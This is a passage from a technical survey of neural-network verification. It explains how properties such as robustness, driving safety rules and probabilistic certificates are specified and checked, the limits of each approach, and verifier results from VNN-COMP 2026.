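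It is a crude substitute. If two versions of a sentence lie at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ in a two-dimensional space, the smallest box around them is the whole unit square, including the corners $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which resemble neither. In 30 dimensions, a box around two such points has about a billion corners. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, exclude some of this extra space by rotating the box to fit the points more closely. But they point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to any sentence, a problem they call the embedding gap.

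Because of this gap, choosing the size of a region involves a compromise. Casadio and colleagues found that larger regions around a sentence contain more new rephrasings of it but are harder to verify. Regions built from actual rephrasings were easier to verify and contained more new ones than simple balls or cubes around one sentence. Even so, when α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 safeNLP cases in 2026, they refuted 662. Each refuted case is a box containing a point that the network mislabels, but that point may not correspond to anything a user could type.

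### Using networks to state the property

If nobody can write a formula for the plausible images, a second network might describe them. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, do this with a generative model, a network $G$ that learns from data how images change. It takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and returns a changed version of $x$. Different values of $z$ might add more or less snow to a picture of a street sign. In simplified form, the property is

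$$\text{for all } z \text{ with } \lVert z\rVert \le \delta:\quad F(G(x, z)) = y,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Since $G$ is itself a network, one can join it to the classifier and give the combination to an ordinary verifier. This avoids MetaRoom's problem with the edge of the chair, because the verifier considers only images that $G$ can produce.

The distribution-shift benchmark applies the method to slanted handwritten digits, using combined networks of 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. In 2026, six tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting eight.

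Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. They point out that a counterexample at least helps to find the fault, because a person can look at the image and decide whether the classifier failed or $G$ generated something absurd. But if $G$ never learned to generate heavy snow, a successful proof doesn't cover heavy snow, and nothing in the verifier's output reveals the omission. Errors that make a specification too weak are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than errors that make it too strict.

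Xie and colleagues use the second network as a judge instead. They train a reference network $g$ whose only task is to detect stop signs, and then verify the driving network $f$ against it:

$$\text{for all images } x:\quad g(x) = \text{yes} \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

Suppose a verifier proves this formula. Whenever $f$ fails to brake for a real stop sign, $g$ must have missed that sign too, so if $g$ misses one sign in 1,000, $f$ fails to brake for at most one in 1,000. Engineers can therefore bound the failure rate of a complicated driving network by testing $g$, which has a single job and is easier to test. But this bound depends on those tests, and on whether the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive. If $g$ never detected anything, the formula would hold whatever $f$ did.

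Xie and colleagues tested the method on a simpler property, which requires $f$ to label an image as a certain traffic sign or handwritten digit whenever $g$ detects that sign or digit. The networks had 30 or 36 hidden neurons. The verifier proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks and found counterexamples for the digit networks, except in one case, when it ran out of time. They had not trained any of the networks to have the property, and they suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

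A property about all images also covers random noise, so many counterexamples are useless. When Xie and colleagues checked how confident a digit classifier was across all possible inputs, none of the counterexamples looked like a digit. They then added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images but tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. When they restricted the property to images the autoencoder reconstructs well, the counterexamples looked much more like digits.

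Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. That would give manufacturers a common standard, but whoever supplied a network would have to show that it recognises stop signs. The German AI organisation appliedAI reviewed the method and says that defining, training and verifying reference networks is itself a challenge.

### Activation patterns

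Another approach takes the specification from the network under test. An activation pattern specifies whether each neuron must be active, must be inactive or may be either. The property is that every input whose activations match a given pattern receives a given label.

Suppose the network with the two neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the earlier example answers "positive" when the first has the larger output. The pattern "first active, second inactive" occurs for every positive $x$, so one proof covers them all. A local robustness proof around $x = 1$ could cover only the numbers between 0 and 2. The condition on the second neuron is unnecessary, because the first is active only when $x$ is positive.

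Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, search for patterns with as few conditions as possible. Their basic method drops one condition at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the property still holds. In one example, they take a slice of the ACAS Xu inputs that represents a head-on encounter and measure how much of the "weak left" advice region each specification covers. Neighbourhoods around three reference points cover 4.2% of the region, while a pattern shared by those points covers 10.6%. A pattern learned from points throughout the region covers 26.4%, which rises to 32.4% when unnecessary conditions are dropped. For the large image network VGG-19, they could only estimate minimal patterns because verifying them was impractical.

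This is a big improvement in coverage, although two thirds of the region remains outside the pattern. A more basic problem is that the pattern comes from the network itself. Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering a whole class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. But if a network mistakes cyclists at night for empty road, those images may well share the activation pattern of empty road. A verifier could then prove that they all receive the label "empty road". The proof would show that the network labels the images consistently, but someone would still have to check whether the labels are correct.

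### Robustness and security

Critics also question how well local robustness protects against attackers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They define a certificate as a guarantee that the network would give every input within a stated distance of the original the same label.

They first point out that such a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, not whether the current label is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, and a classifier that gave every image the same label would receive one for every image.

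The choice of distance measure also matters. Suppose an image has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and a certificate covers all changes up to a Euclidean distance of 1. Changing one input from 0 to 1 reaches that limit, and so does changing every input by 0.01. The certificate therefore does not cover changing every input by slightly more than 0.01, although this is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image and few people would notice it. Attackers can also rotate the image, which hardly alters its appearance but changes many pixels a lot.

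Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search. Their main worry, however, is that a company that believes its model is "guaranteed" robust may neglect other defences, a result they call security theatre.

The first point applies mainly to certificates issued while a system is running. In most verification benchmarks the starting image has a known label, so a proof about the region around it does concern the right answer. Even at run time, a certificate can show that an attack has not changed the network's answer. If an attacker can change an image by at most $\delta$, and the altered image has a certificate for distance $\delta$, then the original image lies within the certified region and gets the same label, though that label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers limited in this way, but an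 attacker with a sticker or a can of spray paint may change the image by more than $\delta$.

An earlier paper defending certification, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), treats local robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A network that changes its answer after an invisible alteration to its input is defective, whatever else it does well. At least for the attacks it covers, certification also ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others soon break it.

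Counterexamples from the 2026 competition support the case for a minimum requirement. One benchmark uses three traffic-sign networks, the best of which classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to local robustness in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any of the other nine.

Current networks still show a large conflict between accuracy and robustness, although according to the same defence it may not be fundamental. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained by leading methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per input classifies 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. In a car, losing that much accuracy would probably cause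 more accidents than the robustness would prevent.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none and object mainly to how people present it. Anyone reporting a proof can address that objection fairly simply by stating the distance, the kind of change and the images covered.

### Drafting specifications with language models

Language models can do some of the work of writing specifications. The developers of safeNLP used the language model Vicuna to rephrase whole sentences, and the rephrasings help determine the size of each box, so a bad rephrasing becomes part of the property. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the original sentence asks whether the user is talking to a human, and Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A network that satisfied a property built from this rephrasing would provably treat it as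 a question about whether the user is talking to a human.

Casadio and colleagues tried to catch such cases by having people judge samples of the rephrasings and by using programs to measure how many words each rephrasing shared with the original and how close their embeddings were. The automatic measures are easy to run but can be misleading. The bad rephrasing is also about conversation, so its embedding may be close to that of the original.

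When a model drafts a logical formula, software can check its grammar and types but can't prove that it matches what someone has in mind. Software can still produce cases for a person to judge. For example, the published bounds of ACAS Xu's Property 3 leave out some approaching intruders. Suppose one draft of the property describes an approaching intruder by $\psi \ge 3.10$ and another by $\lvert\psi\rvert \ge 3.10$. A solver looking for an input on which the drafts disagree might return a heading of −3.12. An engineer would see at once that the first draft is wrong, because it excludes an intruder that is approaching.

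Two other checks take just as little effort. A solver can confirm that at least one input satisfies the property's conditions. If a draft required $\psi \ge 3.20$, every network would satisfy the property, because no heading is that large. Engineers can also try the property on deliberately useless networks, such as the one that always advises "strong left". That network satisfies property 3, so other properties are needed to specify when not to turn.

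None of these checks would catch an omission that all the drafts share. If both drafts left out the negative headings, the solver would find no disagreement, the conditions would be satisfiable, and a verifier could still prove the property for all 42 networks, as Reluplex did in 2017.

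## Specifications that involve people and chance

Some requirements are easy to write down but impossible to satisfy. "The car never collides with anything" can be written as a distance that must stay above zero, without describing a pedestrian in pixels, but no controller can guarantee it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a wide motorway with other cars on every side. If those cars swerve into it, it cannot avoid a collision, and the only sure way to stay out of that position is to remain parked.

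A provable version has to state what the other drivers may do:

$$\text{for all } b \in B:\quad \text{if the others behave as in } b,\ \text{the car does not collide.}$$

Here $B$ is the set of behaviours that the environment model allows. If $B$ contains everything that is physically possible, the property is false for every car. Leaving behaviours out of $B$ makes a proof easier, but the proof stops applying as soon as somebody does one of them. A badly chosen $B$ is a hazard even if every part of the car works. Bensalem and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards caused by incomplete or improper specifications rather than malfunctions.

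### Limits on what other drivers may do

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye based their choice of $B$ on the legal duty of care. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, which includes allowing for other people's ordinary mistakes but not for everything they could conceivably do. The resulting model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires a car never to cause a collision, rather than never to be in one. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including that a driver should not hit a car from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way.

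The rule about hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum distance. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ the time the rear car needs to respond. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most $a$, and afterwards it brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The safe distance is then

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

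The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, if it accelerates until it responds and then brakes as gently as the rule permits. The last term is the front car's stopping distance when it brakes as hard as the model allows.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the limits are $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car covers $30 + 1 + 128 = 159$ metres and the front car 56.25, so the safe distance is 102.75 metres.

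The proof that this is enough works by induction. As long as the distance is safe, the rear car can drive freely. When the distance becomes unsafe, the car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake by at least $b_{\min}$ until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this, so the cars don't collide during the episode, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof for movement along a lane, written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how closely simulated cars follow it.

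All of this depends on the front car braking at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If it can brake at 10, its stopping distance shrinks to 45 metres and the safe distance grows to 114. A car that keeps only 102.75 metres could then hit the front car at about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 km/h, even though it followed the rule throughout. The rear car has no way to measure how hard the front car can brake. Assuming no limit on the front car's braking would be safest, but each car would then have to stay 159 metres behind the one ahead, as if that car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally at such distances, and want regulators to set the limits.

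Cars that react faster and brake harder reduce the conflict. If the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the safe distance with $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s² is only about 39 metres.

The rules also must not conflict with each other. Suppose RSS required a driver to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. If the car in front then braked, the driver would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that avoid this, so a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest one. This keeps the calculation manageable in dense traffic. RSS also doesn't specify how the car makes its decisions, so it can act as a safety check on an unverified network, like the monitor for the car approaching a wall.

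RSS's main strength is that it reduces a vague assumption about other people to a few numbers that engineers and regulators can argue about. However, it guarantees only that a car following its rules won't be to blame for a crash. The car can still be in a fatal crash that someone else caused, and the proof does not limit how often that happens.

### Specifications with probabilities

Engineers can instead replace a hard limit with a probability for each behaviour or disturbance, and prove that the risk of harm stays small. The deterministic certificates for control loops rely on a set of states that the system cannot leave. Under random disturbances there is often no useful set of this kind, because an unlucky series of gusts can push a drone out of almost any region.

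Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. The goal is to prove that, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate is a continuous function $V$ over states with four properties:

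1. $V(x) \ge 0$ for every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ for every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge \dfrac{1}{1-p}$ for every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed $\epsilon > 0$ such that $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \epsilon$ for every state outside the target with $V(x) \le \dfrac{1}{1-p}$. Here $x'$ is the random next state.

For a 99% guarantee, $1/(1-p) = 1/0.01 = 100$, so the certificate $V$ must be at least 100 on every unsafe state. If $q$ is the probability that the system ever reaches a value of at least 100, those runs contribute at least $100q$ to the expected value, and the other runs can't reduce it because $V$ is never negative. But the expected value starts at 1 or less and doesn't rise, so $100q \le 1$ and $q$ is at most 1%. Since a non-negative quantity can't keep falling by a fixed $\epsilon$ on average, the run eventually reaches either the target or a value of at least 100 with probability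 1.

A robot on a row of four tiles shows the conditions at work. Tile 0 is its charging station, it starts on tile 1, and tile 3 is the top of a staircase. At each step it moves one tile towards the station with probability 0.95 and slips one tile towards the stairs with probability 0.05. Let $V$ be 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on tiles 0 to 3. The expected next values are

$$\text{tile 1: } 0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.595, \qquad \text{tile 2: } 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95.$$

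Both are well below the current values of 1 and 10, so the robot has at least a 99% probability of reaching its station without falling. The true risk of a fall is about 0.26%, so the certificate is correct but somewhat conservative.

### How far these certificates reach

For real control tasks, Žikelić and colleagues train $V$ as a neural network together with the controller. The verifier lays a grid over the states, bounds the expected next value of $V$ at each grid point, and requires a margin large enough to cover the states in between. They tested this on three tasks, each with two state variables: a simple linear system, an inverted pendulum, and steering past two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Within a time limit of three hours, they proved success probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%.

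The training could also change the controller, which helped. When the researchers kept poorly trained controllers fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When they let the training adjust these controllers, they obtained guarantees of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still none for the pendulum. The method is therefore better suited to building a controller with a guarantee than to checking an existing one.

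A 10% chance of failure is far too high for a vehicle. Badings, Koops and colleagues explain in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) why higher probabilities of safety could not be proved. For a 99.9999% guarantee, the certificate has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. That is about 10,000 times as steep as the rise to 100 needed for 99%, and a steeper function needs a finer grid. With two state variables and an even grid, the verifier would need about 100 million times as many points.

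Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate instead. To prove a probability of 99.9999%, the logarithm has to rise only from 0 to 13.8, compared with 4.6 for 99%. They also compute tighter limits on how steep the networks are, and refine the grid only where a check fails. Their networks have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table compares the highest probabilities proved.

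| Task | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 99.9999% |
| Planar robot | 3 | – | 99.99% |
| Four-variable task | 4 | – | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs |

The tasks with two state variables took at most two or three minutes on average, and those with three took less than ten. The task with four took up to 90 minutes, so adding state variables causes the same difficulty for these certificates as for the deterministic ones.

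### Why models of people fail

In these tasks the disturbances are drawn independently from a known distribution, but a person's behaviour at one moment depends on what they were doing just before. A driver looking at a phone now will probably still be looking at it a tenth of a second later, so a model that treats these moments as independent would greatly underestimate the risk of a long distraction.

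People also react to the machine, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to argue against relying on simulators. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving program, which developers then replace. In one case in 100 million, the new program makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not reproduce their confusion, because the old program never made that move. Its accuracy for the old program therefore gives no assurance about the new one. The same is true of any model of people fitted to data from an earlier controller.

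Reactions also differ between people. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) observes that some pedestrians adjust their path for a robot while others carry on, and that the mix changes with place and time. A fixed minimum distance can't express how people's expectations shift. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that a robot can satisfy all the constraints on its actions and still come to seem unsafe as trust and social norms change.

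Rare behaviour causes a different problem, because it may be missing from the data altogether. *HABIT* (2026) describes robots trained on recordings in which one person works with one robot. New clothing and unfamiliar body shapes lowered performance only modestly, probably because the researchers had deliberately varied clothing and operators while recording. Two collisions occurred in tests with two people present, both when the people moved at the same time.

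Even a little data about a situation can help a lot. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system designed to miss about 5% of failures. When the data had no runs starting in one half of a room, the system missed many more failures as such starts became common. When a quarter of the runs started there, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often such starts occurred later. Developers can therefore be quite wrong about how often a behaviour occurs, provided they have thought of it.

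### Predictions that lose confidence

A robot can also watch for signs that its model of a person is wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small quadcopter that shares a room with someone walking. Their model makes an action $u$ in state $x$ more likely the better it serves the person's presumed goal:

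$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

The score $Q$ is higher when the total walk to the goal is shorter. Psychologists usually read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, and the robot updates $\beta$ after every observed step.

Suppose the person can either walk straight towards a door or step aside, which makes the walk half a metre longer. The model gives the sidestep a probability of 0.7% with $\beta = 10$ and 49% with $\beta = 0.05$. The robot initially considers the two values equally likely. Then the person steps aside to avoid spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about. This was about 74 times as likely under the low value, so the probability of the high value drops from 50% to 1.3%, and the robot now gives another sidestep a probability of almost 49%.

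The planner rejects any flight path with an estimated collision risk above 1%. A robot that always used $\beta = 10$ would still estimate a 0.7% chance of a sidestep and might fly through the space beside the person, while the robot that updates $\beta$ stays away. For the quadcopter's own motion, Fisac and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute a worst-case bound on how far it can stray from the planned path.

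They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with the quadcopter. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating the confidence made little difference. When they had to avoid a coffee spill, the robot that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than robots with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that updated its confidence was several seconds faster.

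The 1% limit is weaker than it sounds because the planner, to save time, considers only the riskiest moment of a path. If a path has a 1% risk at one moment and a separate 1% risk at another, the total is 2%, but the planner's estimate is 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, and rely on constant replanning to compensate. Their model also assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the replayed recordings could not test this assumption. The robot's confidence estimate drops only after the person has done something unexpected, which may be too late at close range.

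A prediction can also be wrong for a harmless reason, such as a pedestrian making way for a robot. If the robot responds with more caution, it wastes the space it has just gained. *Learning When to Adapt* therefore estimates how strongly each person reacts to the robot and uses this to adjust a cautious navigation network. The evidence for its safety comes from experiments, not from a proof. Even in simulation, *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) fell just short of its 99% safety target, because the network that estimates the safety margin makes errors.

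### When the distribution changes

The guarantee for the robot on the tiles depends on its 5% chance of slipping. Suppose somebody mops the floor and the chance rises to 15%, the kind of change researchers call a distribution shift. The expected next value on tile 1 is then 1.585, which is above the current value of 1, so the certificate is no longer valid. The true risk of falling is now about 2.6%, above the guaranteed 1%.

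Engineers often have only measurements of the disturbances and don't know their distribution. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, construct barrier certificates from a finite sample of disturbances. With a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, the sample is representative enough that an accepted certificate is correct. A correct certificate means that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps with at least the stated probability. Engineers can calculate in advance how many measurements they need, but the measurements must be independent and come from the distribution the system will face in use.

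A stronger approach proves the property for a whole family of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) covers every input distribution with a given mean and covariance. The method bounds the average outcome in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%, so it accounts for how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen.

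Such generality can require a much wider safety margin. For example, a sensor's error might have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they exceed 23 centimetres in 1% of cases. If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation, they have to allow for errors of more than 99 centimetres in 1% of cases, so the robot needs a margin more than four times as wide.

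Other methods cover all distributions within a set distance of the one that engineers sampled. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) computes reachable sets large enough to contain each sampled run even after a disturbance of size $R$. If the outcomes shift by an average of $\mu$, at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of them can move further than $R$, and the guarantee weakens by a term that depends on this ratio. For example, if $\mu$ is 1 centimetre and $R$ is 50 centimetres, the fraction is at most 2%.

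The results for controllers come with further conditions. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, bound how much performance a controller can lose through a distribution shift, but their practical method applies only to linear systems over a limited time. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) guarantees safety only at planning steps where the planner finds a solution. The planner probably fails to find one most often in crowded situations, where people most need the guarantee.

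Someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow. That number plays the same role as the braking limit in RSS, but it is harder to judge. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but few people could estimate the Wasserstein distance between this year's pedestrian behaviour and next year's.

Engineers can monitor for the shift instead of predicting it. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) observe the certificate's value while the system runs and test whether it still falls on average as it should. A single rise doesn't prove that the certificate has failed, because chance alone can cause one. The monitor therefore places imaginary bets that the value will fall by less than the certificate requires. It starts with one unit of money and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. As long as the certificate is valid, no betting strategy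 can make a profit on average. By the same argument that bounds the risk of a supermartingale, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%.

One of their examples is a robot that should slip backwards on a quarter of its steps. Suppose the monitor multiplies its money by 1.375 after each slip and by 0.875 after each forward step. If the robot starts slipping on half of its steps, the money grows by about 10% per step, and the monitor raises the alarm after roughly 32 steps.

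Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In a simulated building with a 12% heating loss, the best monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. With an 8% loss, it needed 3,043. When the researchers weakened another controller by 5%, every monitor missed the violation in more than half the runs. Such delays may be acceptable for heating, but a car that takes ten observations per second would need 73 seconds to collect 732, and at 30 metres per second it would travel more than 2 kilometres in that time.

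## Whether verification can keep up with the size of networks

A well-stated property is of little use if no verifier can prove or disprove it. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and tools now check them in seconds. Networks that process camera images have thousands of inputs and often millions of parameters, and large language models have billions of parameters.

### Why the worst cases are hard

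Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can see why by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. In the puzzle 3-SAT, each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a fast method for all its instances would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Take this formula:

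$$(p \lor q \lor r)\ \land\ (\lnot p \lor \lnot q \lor r)\ \land\ (\lnot p \lor q \lor \lnot r).$$

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One neuron per clause can output 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

$$c_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p-q-r),\quad c_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-r-1),\quad c_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p-q+r-1).$$

The output $y_1 = 1 - c_1 - c_2 - c_3$ is then 1 if all the clauses are true and less than 1 otherwise. For example, if $p = q = 1$ and $r = 0$, the second clause is false and $y_1 = 0$.

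Fractions could cheat this test. Setting every variable to ½ gives $y_1 = 1$ for any 3-SAT formula, because three halves always add up to more than 1. A second output rules this out:

$$y_2 = \sum_{x \in \{p,q,r\}} \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)\big).$$

Each term is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The property to verify is that no inputs from 0 to 1 give both $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. A counterexample, such as $p = 0$, $q = 1$, $r = 0$, solves the puzzle, and a proof would show that the puzzle has no solution.

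Encoding a 3-SAT formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses as a ReLU network takes $c + 2v$ hidden neurons, so the network is hardly larger than the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. The encoding needs only one hidden layer, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) likewise states that verification is already NP-hard for two-layer networks. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP contains 100 formulas encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses each.

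NP-hardness doesn't determine how fast verification time must grow. Until October 2026, theorists commonly assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Through encodings like the one above, the hypothesis implied that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2025 Vincent Froese and colleagues also used it to argue that, for networks with few inputs, going through all the linear pieces is essentially the best general method.

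An AI system from OpenAI has since refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Both of these lower bounds have therefore lost their support. The NP-hardness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't automatically provide a faster verifier. The encoding turns puzzles into networks, so a faster method for puzzles helps with networks only if someone can translate networks into puzzles without making the formula much larger.

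The theoretical limits are stricter for some kinds of network. Bollig shows that a basic question about recurrent networks, which read inputs of any length, is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every such network.

These results all concern the worst case. Boolean satisfiability is NP-hard, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Finding out how hard real networks are to verify therefore requires running verifiers on them.

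### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

Bound propagation is fast because it encloses each neuron's ReLU curve between straight lines instead of considering both cases. For a neuron whose input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the tightest such enclosure is a triangle:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of methods, including intervals and CROWN, cannot do better than a linear program that uses this triangle for every neuron. They called the limit a convex relaxation barrier.

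Two neurons are enough to show it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The true maximum of $y$ is 2. Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow outputs of up to $(x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $(x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. These add up to $x_1 + 2$, which reaches 3. No choice of slopes for the lower lines changes this, so none of these methods can prove $y \le 2.5$ without splitting. Splitting on the first neuron alone isn't enough, because the upper bound is still 3 when that neuron is active, so the verifier must also split on the second.

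The triangles fail here because they allow both neurons to be at their loosest point at the same time. A constraint that covers the pair, $a_1 + a_2 \le x_1 + 1$, gives the true maximum. But a network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and even more larger groups, so a verifier has to choose which constraints to add. α,β-CROWN uses a method called cutting planes to find useful ones. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* keeps some of the links between neurons by breaking a deep network into many two-layer problems. Even these are NP-hard, so it approximates them.

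Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the triangle programs exactly for image networks. This barely narrowed the gap between the inputs verifiers could prove safe and those attacks could break. Faster or better-tuned versions of the same approximation were therefore unlikely to help much, and the strongest tools since have combined it with branch and bound.

### Scores in 2026

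The best measurements of what verification tools can handle come from VNN-COMP. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 cases, and each case had a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, however many cases it had. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279. The table shows how many cases some of the tools settled.

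| Tool | Cases settled | Share | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 41% | 683 | 695 |

Bak and Wehbe had an AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, write Vibecheck in two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines nearly every method in the field, including zonotopes, star sets, MILP and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. It settled more than twice as many cases as nnenum, the same group's older tool, but nnenum entered only about half the benchmarks and used no graphics processor.

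Building a leading verifier used to take a team several years, so AI has clearly made this engineering much less laborious. It is less clear that AI has improved the underlying methods. Bak and Wehbe describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", and Vibecheck finished just behind the established leader.

The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 16 regular benchmarks for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In that year the largest network, VGG16, was in a secondary track for benchmarks that fewer than half the participants had voted for, but in 2026 it was in the regular track.

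### Why 94% is misleading

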